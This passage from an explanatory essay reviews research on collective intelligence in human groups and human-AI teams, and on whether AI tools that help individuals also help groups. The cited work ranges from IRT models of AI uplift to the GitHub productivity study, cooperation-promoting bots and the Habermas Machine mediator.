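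We could separate the two possibilities by moving people between teams. If the same people raise the score of every team they join, the ability is theirs. If a team's results fall when we break it up, and its members do no better than average on other teams, then e accounted for much of its score. Woolley and colleagues gave each group a single session, so we cannot distinguish these cases very well from their data.

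### The critics

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) argued that the collective intelligence factor is mostly individual intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. Neither the share of women nor turn-taking helped explain these differences.

One likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of tasks. Many of Bates and Gupta's tasks, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns, closely resembled ordinary intelligence tests. On a puzzle whose answer everyone can recognise as correct, a group needs only one member to find it. If each of three people has a 50% chance, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time, and if each has a 70% chance, this rises to 97%. Typing a long text into one shared document also takes coordination, because three fast typists can lose time by overwriting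 one another. Researchers who test groups mostly on puzzles will therefore tend to find that groups are as clever as their members, while those who use mostly joint typing will find that coordination matters.

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 14 studies of the collective intelligence factor and found reasons to doubt both sides. Across eight samples, the factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with group performance on a later task. In the five samples that also recorded members' IQ, the average correlation between IQ and the later task was only 0.06. But three earlier pooled analyses, drawing on a wider range of research about groups, had put the average correlation between members' IQ and group performance at 0.28, so the factor predicted performance about as well as IQ had in older research. About 80% of the studies they reviewed were also too small to detect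 such correlations reliably.

Results also differed by research team. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by other researchers failed at least in part. Only 7 of the 19 samples came from those other researchers. Bates and Gupta's attempt is counted as a failure, although they did find a strong first factor in their groups, which they attributed to IQ. Members' IQ had an average correlation of 0.32 with the factor in the other researchers' data, compared with 0.10 in the studies by Woolley's group.

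Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, challenged the idea of a single factor. They pooled correlations from 745 teams and adjusted for whether the teams had met in person or online. After this adjustment, the average correlation between different types of task was close to zero, and three factors fitted the data better than one: producing ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks. If so, a team that is good at brainstorming may be no better than others at settling a dispute. But the analysis was preliminary, and the adjustment seems to have had a large effect. Rowe and colleagues looked at many of the same studies without adjusting them and found that 163 of 171 correlations between tasks were positive.

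A month after that review, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) published the largest analysis so far, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They reported strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted its score best, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. Woolley and Thomas Malone co-authored both this analysis and the original study, so it does not settle the doubts about independent replication.

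The result about collaboration may also be partly circular. Woolley describes three measures of collaboration: how much work members put in, how well they divide and order the tasks, and whether the people best at each part do it. The test platform records these while the group takes the test. A group that types more words gets credit for effort and also a higher score for typing. So the measures may partly reflect good performance rather than explain it. An experiment that randomly assigns people to groups and changes how the groups collaborate could provide independent evidence.

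The evidence about social sensitivity is weak as well. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study of university students, found no significant relationship between collective intelligence and social sensitivity, turn-taking or the share of women, though conscientious members did seem to help. Part of the problem is the eyes test. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many people score near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Yet *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found that the test's scores predicted collective intelligence just as well when group members could only type messages to one another. Those members could not see one another's eyes, so if the result holds up, the test must measure something broader than reading eyes, such as the ability to work out what other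 people are thinking.

The case for one general ability of groups is therefore doubtful, but improving groups doesn't depend on there being one. If Graf and colleagues are right that there are three factors, each could still depend on how members work together. The choice between the aims of AI research depends on the size of e, which these studies suggest varies with the task. It is probably small for puzzles that one clever member can solve, and larger for work in which members can get in one another's way.

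### One ability for working alone, another for working with AI

A person and a chatbot also form a small group. In the preprint *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested whether working well with AI is just a matter of being good at the task. If it is, an employer could pair the best solo workers with the best model. The study used a form of item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who have answered questions of different difficulty.

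Such a model gives each person two abilities. In simplified form, the probability that person i answers question j correctly is

working alone: P = L(θᵢ − βⱼ)

working with AI model m: P = L(κᵢ + αₘ − βⱼ)

where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. (The e in this function is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and has nothing to do with the e in the team's score.)

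| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θᵢ | the person's ability when working alone |
| κᵢ | the person's ability when working with AI |
| αₘ | how much AI model m contributes |
| βⱼ | the difficulty of the question |

Suppose Maria is better than Tom at solving problems alone but worse at using a chatbot. Let the question have difficulty 0.5 and the chatbot contribute 1.

| | θ | κ | Chance of a right answer alone | Chance with AI |
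|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 0.2 | 62% | 67% |
| Tom | 0 | 0.6 | 38% | 75% |

An employer who chose by solo test results would pick Maria, although Tom does better when both have the AI. If ability with the AI (κ) always rose and fell with solo ability (θ), this could not happen, and a model with one ability per person would predict people's answers as well as a model with two.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the preprint, reports that the model with two abilities predicted better by 50.9 units of expected log predictive density, a measure of how much probability a model assigns to answers that were not used to fit it. The difference is about five times its standard error of 10.2.

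Riedl and Weidmann analyzed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. They estimate that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23. People with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with lower ability gained more. Both models are now old, and newer ones could change how large the gains are and who receives them.

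Riedl and Weidmann call these gains "synergy", but the figures measure uplift because they compare people with AI to people working alone. Synergy in the stricter sense compares people with AI to the better of people alone and AI alone, and pooled experiments have found an average loss on that measure. Calculating it requires the AI's score alone. A company blog post, *your smartest employees might be your worst ai collaborators* (2025), gives 71% for GPT-4o alone, 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people with Llama. The reported gains of 23 points with Llama and 29 with GPT-4o then imply that people scored 55% alone and 84% with GPT-4o. Synergy would be +13 points with GPT-4o and +23 with Llama.

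That would be a remarkable result, and it needs checking against the data. If people are right 55% of the time, Llama is right 39% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 73% of cases, so even someone who always knew which to believe would fall short of 78%. People and Llama may have reached answers in conversation that neither would have found alone, as happens when a wrong but relevant suggestion reminds someone of the right method. Or the figures may not be comparable, for example because the model had to answer in a different format when it worked alone.

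*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that the people who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. This is hard to explain if people with a high κ just pass the AI's answer on more often, because that should help them only on questions the AI can solve.

Theory of mind seems to distinguish these people, who work out what the AI does and doesn't know and adapt what they tell it. For example, someone who realises that the AI cannot see their earlier attempt will describe it and ask where it went wrong, instead of writing "solve this" and getting a general answer. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with AI, but no better alone. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with how well the same person did this from moment to moment, so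 the skill may depend partly on attention rather than being a fixed trait.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* adds that at a theory-of-mind score of zero, people got no benefit from AI. The estimate is −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are log-odds, as is usual in such models, the upper end would raise a 50% chance of success to 67%, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Also, nobody randomly assigned people to have more or less theory of mind. A much better test of whether theory of mind causes the gains would be to train some users to take the AI's perspective and compare them with users who spent the same time on something else.

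Chang, Anderson and Hofman, in *ChatBench*, similarly found that a language model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people who used it. They collected 7,336 conversations in which people worked through test questions with one of two models. This may not be independent evidence, because Riedl and Weidmann's data have the same structure and could come from the same conversations. But both results count against choosing an AI system, or the person to use it, by how well each scores alone.

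### Two colleagues, or one person with AI?

Many teams are meant to bring together people who know different things. If an AI system can supply what a second person would have known, a company may need only one person. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered field experiment on this, publishing their plan before they had the results. They looked at three things people get from a team: better performance, other people's expertise and companionship.

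The 2025 working paper that preceded the article describes 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, who worked on real product-development problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without generative AI. Each pair had one specialist from the commercial side and one from research and development. The table shows how much better their solutions were than those of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations:

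| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | (baseline) | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. For average quality, the AI and the second person were largely substitutes. Adding a colleague raised average quality by 0.24 for someone without AI but by only 0.02 for someone with it, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher than individuals without it, less than the 0.61 expected if the benefits of a colleague and an AI added up.

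This is probably because the AI supplied much of the same knowledge. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. People who used AI also reported more positive feelings about the work, which some might otherwise have got from a colleague.

But the experiment does not show that teams no longer matter. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce solutions in the top 10%, and a company that plans to launch only its best idea may care more about those than about the average. The experiment also measured proposals, and turning a proposal into a product takes people in several departments to build it, pay for it and sell it. They may be more willing to do this if they helped write the proposal. And no group consisted of AI alone, so the experiment cannot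 show how much a person working with AI but without a teammate contributed.

The result is also weak evidence of what a team could do with an AI built for teams. The participants used general-purpose chatbots, which answer whoever is typing. A pair might gain more from a system that detected when one person knew something the other needed.

### An agent that keeps track of who knows what

In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) designed an agent to do this. They used data from 145 people in 29 teams of five, who had to solve a fictional art theft by chat. For each part of the mystery, such as who did it, each person received one clue that the whole team had and one that nobody else had. Together, the clues made the answer obvious, but people did not know which of their own clues were unique.

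Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups are often bad at solving one because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows. People tend to assume that others already have the same information, so they see no need to share it. Making each member better at reasoning would not bring the missing clue into the conversation. After five minutes, 66.2% of the participants named the right culprit.

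Westby and Riedl then gave each person a simulated agent that saw the same clues and messages. The agent estimates what its own person believes, and separately what each teammate believes, and updates these estimates after every message. It then combines them:

P(suspect) ∝ P_own(suspect) × P₁(suspect)^α × P₂(suspect)^α × …

The exponent α sets how much weight the agent gives to the teammates' beliefs. At α = 0 it ignores them, and at α = 1 they count as much as its own player's. Suppose there are two suspects, the cook and the guard. The agent's player puts 60% probability on the cook, but two teammates each put 70% on the guard. With α = 0, the agent also picks the cook. With α = 1, the cook scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 and the guard scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, which gives the guard a 78% probability after normalizing.

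The agent can also use its estimates to decide what to pass on. It chooses the message that would bring a teammate's beliefs closest to its own, and sends nothing if no message would bring them closer. In the simulation, each agent could send one message to each teammate its person was in contact with.

| | Right culprit |
|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 66.2% |
| Agents, same messages | 77.2% |
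| Agents, plus one random message to each contact | 79.0% |
| Agents, plus one chosen message to each contact | 82.1% |

Most of the improvement, 11 of the 16 points, came from making better use of the messages people had received. Another 1.8 points came from sending any message at all, and the remaining 3.1 came from choosing the message according to what the teammate seemed to believe. People did worse when they had more teammates to talk to, even though they had access to more clues. The agents did best in those positions. People also gave too little weight to vague hints that ruled somebody out.

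These answers came from the agents, and no human received any of the extra messages. Someone already overwhelmed by four conversations might ignore a fifth message, however well chosen. The researchers also classified all the messages by hand. They picked the agent's settings for the highest accuracy on the same 29 teams, so its measured accuracy is probably too high. Today's language models could probably do the classifying despite their uneven theory of mind, so a live trial should now be much easier to run.

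The agent may be useful even if it never speaks. Westby and Riedl used it to estimate how informative each message would be to the person receiving it. In the first quarter of a team's conversation, this measure accounted for about 8% of the variation in final results, compared with 3% at most for the eyes test in the larger set of 1,356 groups. The number of messages did not predict results. Good teams exchanged new information early and then confirmed what they had agreed, while weak teams were still sharing new information when time ran out. A manager could in principle use this measure to spot a struggling team before it failed, but 29 teams are too few to rely on.

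### How to test a group that includes AI

Researchers have begun to extend the theory of collective intelligence to groups that include both people and AI. RBC-Ukraine reports that Woolley and researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT published a framework in *PNAS Nexus* that divides a team's thinking into attention, memory and reasoning. In this framework, AI watches for anomalies that a tired person would miss, gives members quick access to the team's knowledge, and proposes solutions. People supply context and judge the proposals by their fairness and long-term consequences. For the team to do better than its members could alone, everyone needs a clear role, a realistic idea of the AI's limits, ongoing joint training and a shared understanding of the goal.

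These conditions are sensible, but some restate the problem. One is that people have a realistic idea of the AI's limits, which they lacked in experiments where they overruled it at the wrong times. Woolley also wants people to keep the final say, particularly in fields such as health care and finance. That may be right for accountability, but in past experiments it often lowered accuracy when the AI was better at the task. The framework would be easier to judge if its supporters predicted which condition matters most for which task, then tested teams with and without it.

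The existing test of collective intelligence would be a natural starting point for studying groups that include an AI. It has four kinds of task, in which groups generate ideas, choose an answer, negotiate over conflicting interests or carry something out together. One negotiating task is a game in which each member picks a number from 1 to 5 without talking. Everyone gains most if all pick 5, but anyone who picks 5 loses points if somebody else picks 1, so the members have to trust one another. Replacing one member with an AI would show whether people trust it as much as they trust each other.

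Other tasks would no longer distinguish better groups from worse ones. For example, a group can retype a page quickly only if its members coordinate, but an AI could do it alone in a second, so if every group had that AI, they would all get full marks. A factor also describes only differences between groups. If an AI raised every group's score on every task by 20 points, every group would have improved, but the factor would not change. Researchers will therefore need to test the same groups with and without AI, test the AI alone, and compare the actual scores.

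A group's ability is harder to separate from its members' ability when they work together for a long time. Most experiments so far lasted from a few minutes to a day, but a company may keep the same AI system in a team for years. If the system remembers earlier projects, a bad decision in one can affect its advice on later ones. The system may also hold a perfect record of every meeting, but that doesn't improve the team's memory if nobody thinks to consult it. To find out whether the team has learned anything, researchers would have to give it new problems every few months and see whether it solves them better than a new team with the same people and the same AI, but no shared history.

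## Does AI that helps each person help the group?

In the hypothetical two-road example, assistants that served every driver well made the average journey longer. Studies of real writers and programmers have found milder versions of the same problem. People's work can become more alike when many of them use the same AI, and speeding up one stage of a job with AI can make work pile up at the next. Other researchers have built AI to help groups directly, and some of their systems would have looked useless or even harmful if tested only on individual users.

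### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. 95 of them wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea to start from, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers could use GPT-4. "Usefulness" in the table means that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book.

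| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

As in the customer-support centre, the weakest participants gained the most. Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. With up to five ideas from AI, people who scored low on this test wrote stories that were 10.7% more novel and 11.5% more useful. This brought them level with the people who scored highest, whose stories hardly changed.

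To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used a language model to turn each story into a list of numbers, so that stories with similar content have similar lists. They then compared each story with the average of the others written under the same conditions. The rise of 0.87 points out of 100 was about a tenth of the range among stories that people wrote alone, which was only 8.1 points. Stories written with AI help were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than stories written alone, which suggests that writers anchored on what they read first.

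Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI while the public gets a narrower range of stories. Their evidence is stronger for the benefit to writers than for the harm to the public. People rated the stories one at a time, not as a collection, so the experiment cannot show that readers were worse off. Someone who reads one story a week might accept a little less variety in exchange for a better story. The writers could not have reported either effect, since those with AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than the others did.

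Lost variety does the most damage when a group needs only one success. Suppose ten research teams are looking for a treatment, each by a different approach with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An AI adviser then raises each team's chance to 15%, but it recommends the same approach to all ten, so they succeed or fail together. Every team now has a better chance than before, yet the chance that anyone finds a treatment has fallen to 15%. If the teams instead spread themselves over k approaches, each with a 15% chance, the group's chance is

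1 − 0.85^k

which exceeds 65% only if k is at least 7. The group can therefore afford to lose some variety, but not most of it.

Later reviews accept the finding but add little evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 literature review, describes AI as both a creative equaliser and a creative homogeniser, but it relies partly on Doshi and Hauser's own experiment. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, also from 2026, cites separate research in which AI assistance increased the number of ideas but not their overall variety. The suggested cause is that language models favour the most probable text, so different users get similar suggestions. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may offer a wider or narrower range of suggestions.

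The problem may be fairly easy to reduce. A company whose tool serves thousands of writers could track the ideas the tool has suggested and offer the next writer something different. Each writer would lose little, since an unused idea is often as good as a popular one. But a developer who tests the tool on one writer at a time has no reason to add this feature.

### Much more code, slightly more software

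The second problem arises when one person's output is another person's input. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. When programmers finish a small piece of work, they save it as a "commit". They then open a "pull request" to ask others to check the change before it becomes part of the project. Eventually someone packages the project as a "release" that people can install.

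The study covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the estimated increase 21 to 30 weeks after a programmer adopted each kind.

| | Autocomplete | Agents alongside | Agents alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
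| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | none | 30.5% |

The last column gives the paper's headline figures, a 180% rise in coding activity (commits) and a 30% rise in releases. Adding the three estimates assumes that someone who adopts all three tools gets the full benefit of each. The sum also slightly exaggerates the gap between the two increases, because agents that work alone cannot publish a release. The gap is still large without these agents, with commits up 145% and releases up 30.5%.

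Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by "weak links". Each stage of the work combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as reading and testing the code, and a lot of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. With their estimates, a standard economic formula for this kind of production becomes

y = (0.75 × x^−3 + 0.25 × h^−3)^(−1/3)

Here y is the output of a stage, x is the output of the stage before and h is human effort, each relative to its level before AI. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so x = 3.28. If human effort stays the same (h = 1), the formula gives y = 1.54, which means the number of files changed should rise by 54%. The actual rise was 51%. Applying the formula to each of the four later stages in turn predicts a 9% rise in releases, and the actual rise was 10%.

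Now suppose that AI could write unlimited code. The first term disappears, and y cannot exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. After the remaining stages, releases would rise by about 9.5%, barely more than the 9% that the formula predicts for autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's two main parameters to fit the autocomplete results, so its close match with those results does not confirm the theory. Agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the 9.5% limit, which the formula can explain if they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

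In a team, someone else often has to do the next stage of the work. Suppose five programmers each submit four changes a week, and one colleague can check 24. With AI, each programmer submits ten, a rise of 150%. The team's output rises by only 20%, from 20 changes to 24, because the colleague can't check any more, and 26 unchecked changes join the queue every week. Giving the programmers a better tool would not increase the team's output further, but a tool that doubled the reviewer's speed would double it.

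The GitHub figures do not show how often this happens. Many programmers on the site work alone, and they too may write code faster than they can test and publish it. So the study is good evidence of a bottleneck somewhere in the work, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck is in how people work together.

The study also did not assign the tools at random. People tend to adopt a tool just before a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a programmer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. As a further check, they tracked commits after people adopted two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23% more commits months later. Some of the AI effect could therefore come from programmers adopting tools as they get busier, though 23% is far below the 109% increase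 for agents that work alongside people.

The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four places where people download programs: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. AI that helps people produce more also does not give anyone more time to read or use what is produced. For a similar pattern in books, Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

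### Bots that sometimes choose badly

The programmers and writers used tools made for one person. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether a few very simple programs could help a whole group solve a problem. They recruited 4,000 people for a game in which 20 players each occupy one point in a network and choose one of three colours. The group wins when no two neighbours have the same colour, but players can see only their neighbours' colours. The group has five minutes, and everyone earns more the sooner it finishes.

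This is a common-interest situation, but a group can still get stuck when everyone behaves sensibly. Take a simpler case with four people in a row and only two colours:

green – orange – orange – green

The two people in the middle clash. If either switches to green, they will clash with their other neighbour instead, so neither has a reason to switch. But if the third person does switch, the clash moves to the right-hand end, and the fourth person can end it by switching to orange. The group can reach the solution only if someone first makes a switch that does not help them.

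In some games, Shirado and Christakis replaced three people with bots. The bots picked a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, and otherwise picked the colour that caused the fewest clashes. The researchers placed the bots at the points with the most neighbours, at the points with the fewest, or at random. The three levels of randomness and three kinds of placement made nine versions to compare with games among people only.

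| | Solved within five minutes | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 of 30 games (67%) | 232.4 seconds |
| Three central bots with 10% randomness | 17 of 20 games (85%) | 103.1 seconds |

Only this version clearly did better than the games without bots (p = 0.015). An overall test had already shown that the versions differed (p = 0.024), which makes it less likely that this one result among nine was luck. Bots with no randomness made people more rigid and left groups stuck for longer, while bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. The bots with 10% helped most in networks with few possible solutions. They helped about as much as fixing three points in advance at colours from a known solution, although the bots had no information about the rest of the network.

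The benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours, as pairs of people with no link to a bot also spent less time stuck. People in central positions became more willing to try an unpromising colour, while people at the edges became less willing. A further experiment with 340 people had similar results, even though they knew that some of the other players were bots.

Bots that sometimes chose at random helped the whole group finish sooner, but testing single users would not have shown this benefit. A random choice often creates a new clash for the bot and its neighbours, and people were less satisfied with their neighbours the more random the bots were. By either measure, the best bot would be one that never chose at random.

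The players lacked understanding, one of the four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues describe, because they could not see what was happening elsewhere in the network. The bots helped the group search without supplying that understanding. This worked because the researchers had chosen the bots' positions and behaviour with the whole group in mind. Of the four capabilities, that design comes closest to an institution. The result also suggests that AI can improve a group without being at all intelligent.

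### Machines that can make an offer

Random moves do not help when one player can gain at another's expense. Jacob Crandall and colleagues studied such cases in the preprint *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), using S#, an algorithm that learns how to play repeated games with a partner. People played against S# or against one another. In some of the games, players could also send messages from a fixed list before each round. Economists call this cheap talk, because the messages don't directly change the payoffs or commit players to anything.

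Talk of this kind could not save the 100 drivers, because each could gain by breaking a promise. Repetition changes that. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. After each round there is a probability δ of another. If a player's first defection ends cooperation for good, then on average

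always cooperating earns 3 / (1 − δ)

defecting now earns 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is 0.5 or more. With δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. But constant defection is also stable. If each player expects the other to defect, a player who tries cooperating alone gets 0 that round. The players need to switch together, and a message such as "let's both cooperate" can get them to do so because both have a reason to do what it proposes.

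Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair across the three games. People who played with S# rated it about as good as people at using messages to encourage cooperation. Communication was therefore the capability that raised cooperation, and repeated play gave players a reason to keep their word. Since people gained as much from messages as S# did, being able to send messages probably mattered more than any special skill S# had.

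A developer who tested S# only with copies of itself would have underestimated the importance of messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a 2020 follow-up, reports that without messages, S# cooperated much better with similar machines than with people. Its game had two kinds of fair outcome, a safe one that wastes resources and a riskier one that is more efficient. A player that can't send messages may find it hard to show that it is aiming for the riskier outcome.

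Measuring how individual users do would detect this improvement, because people earn more when both players cooperate. But it would not show whether a user earned more by cooperating or by exploiting their partner. In the game above, someone who cooperates with a partner every round averages 3 points, and so does someone who defects every round against a partner who cooperates in half of them. The partner averages 3 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

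The published 2018 version, *Cooperating with machines*, covers five repeated games that represent different kinds of conflict. Each had two players who could see everything relevant to the game. The study is much weaker evidence about larger groups, where a defector can be hard to single out.

### Choosing who plays with whom

One way to deal with defectors in a larger group is to change who interacts with them. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an AI "planner" to do this. In their game, 16 people play 15 rounds for real money, and each has links to some of the others. A player who cooperates pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 0.1. With k neighbours, c of whom cooperate, a player earns

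0.1c − 0.05k by cooperating

0.1c by defecting

A player with four cooperative neighbours earns 0.2 by cooperating and 0.4 by defecting. If everyone defects, no one earns anything. After each round, the planner uses the whole network and everyone's last choice to suggest links to make or break. The players decide whether to accept the suggestions.

The planner learned by trial and error with simulated players, because training it on real groups would have taken far too long. McKee and colleagues then tested it on real people and compared it with three alternatives:

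| How links changed | Groups | Players cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Links never changed | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that grouped cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

On average, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start, so cooperation grew only under the planner. The third method in the table is based on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which bots intervened in people's choice of partners and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The method did less well in the newer experiment, but the set-ups differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

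The usual theory is that cooperators should stick together and shut out defectors, which gives defectors a reason to reform. The planner used a gentler approach. The table shows how often it suggested a change when it could.

| Pair of players | Suggested a new link | Suggested breaking a link |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperator, one defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

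The planner kept defectors apart and moved them into small groups of cooperators. It was most welcoming at the start and protected cooperators more as the game went on. Small groups may help because the temptation to defect grows with the number of neighbours. A player with six neighbours saves 0.3 by defecting, while a player with two saves only 0.1. McKee and colleagues also think people tend to copy cooperation when they see it. However, nobody can read either reason directly from the planner's neural network.

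Dafoe and colleagues would class the planner as an institution. Measuring individual users would have missed what it achieved, because the benefit of cooperation appears only when we compare whole groups. Under the planner, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. Anyone comparing players within a group would therefore conclude that defecting pays, and an assistant that maximised its own user's earnings in each round would recommend it.

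The planner's lenient treatment of defectors may also be a weakness, because someone who understood its strategy might defect on purpose and wait for cooperative neighbours to arrive. People played only fifteen rounds with strangers, so they had little time to discover this. Using such a planner in a group for months would be a much harder test.

Other researchers have since applied the method to shared resources. *Deep mechanism design* reviews this research, in which AI learns rules that give people better incentives. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI planner that handed out resources from a common pool. Each person could either keep the resources or return them with interest. The planner learned to adjust how much it gave according to how much the pool held, and to give less for a while to people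 who kept everything. The players earned more in total than under simpler rules of unrestricted welfare or conditional cooperation, and their gains were roughly equal.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this to larger networks and turns the trained planner's behaviour into readable rules based on how much of the resource is left and how many links a player has. Such rules could ease the worry that people will reject an institution they don't understand. But the players were simulated and changed strategy by a fixed formula, so the study is weak evidence about how people would respond.

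### Writing a statement for people who disagree

In all these games, the researchers could measure the group's success in seconds or money. Political disagreement has no such score. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that tries to write a statement that people on both sides will endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who argue freely under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

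1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to choose a winner.
4. The system repeats this to produce several winning drafts. The participants rank them, then each writes a private criticism of the one that comes top.
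5. The system writes new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants rank these too.

The voting rule gives everyone's ranking equal weight and prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. The system passes information between people who never confront one another, much as a human mediator does by meeting each side separately.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom and included several controls. In the first, one member of each six-person group was trained as a mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still endorsed them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, and nobody could criticise and revise the statements in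 this experiment, so a professional might have done better.

The second control tested whether the criticisms improved the statements. People preferred revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time, but they might have liked whatever came last. Tessler and colleagues therefore had another set of groups write criticisms and then compare new statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had seen the criticisms. The groups ranked the statements from that version higher.

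Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in people's own views as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the system. One person who joins the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In the most important control, members of another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their agreement did not change.

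So mediation brought people's views closer together, but the mediator may not have to be an AI. Views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, although Tessler and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. The AI's main advantage may be that it can write a statement in seconds and could in theory read hundreds of opinions.

Tessler and colleagues built their AI mediator by training Chinchilla, an older language model, for the task. They found evidence that it performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they instructed but did not train for the task. Both models are now old, and a current model might need less of this training. Still, the comparison supports the view that training a model to mediate can matter more than its general capability.

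The system used two of the four capabilities. It helped people communicate, and its fixed procedure of ranking, criticism and revision is a small institution. Measuring users individually would capture part of the result, because each person can say how much they like a statement, but it would not show whether the group had become less divided. A chatbot that helped each person argue more forcefully for their original opinion might also score well on an individual measure.

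### What happens to the minority, and does agreement last?

A statement can win wide support while leaving out the views of people who object. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". With the majority's opinions at 0 and the minority's at 1, the first statements averaged 0.29, which matched the minority's 29% share of the groups. The revised statements averaged 0.36, so the criticisms gave the minority slightly more influence than its share.

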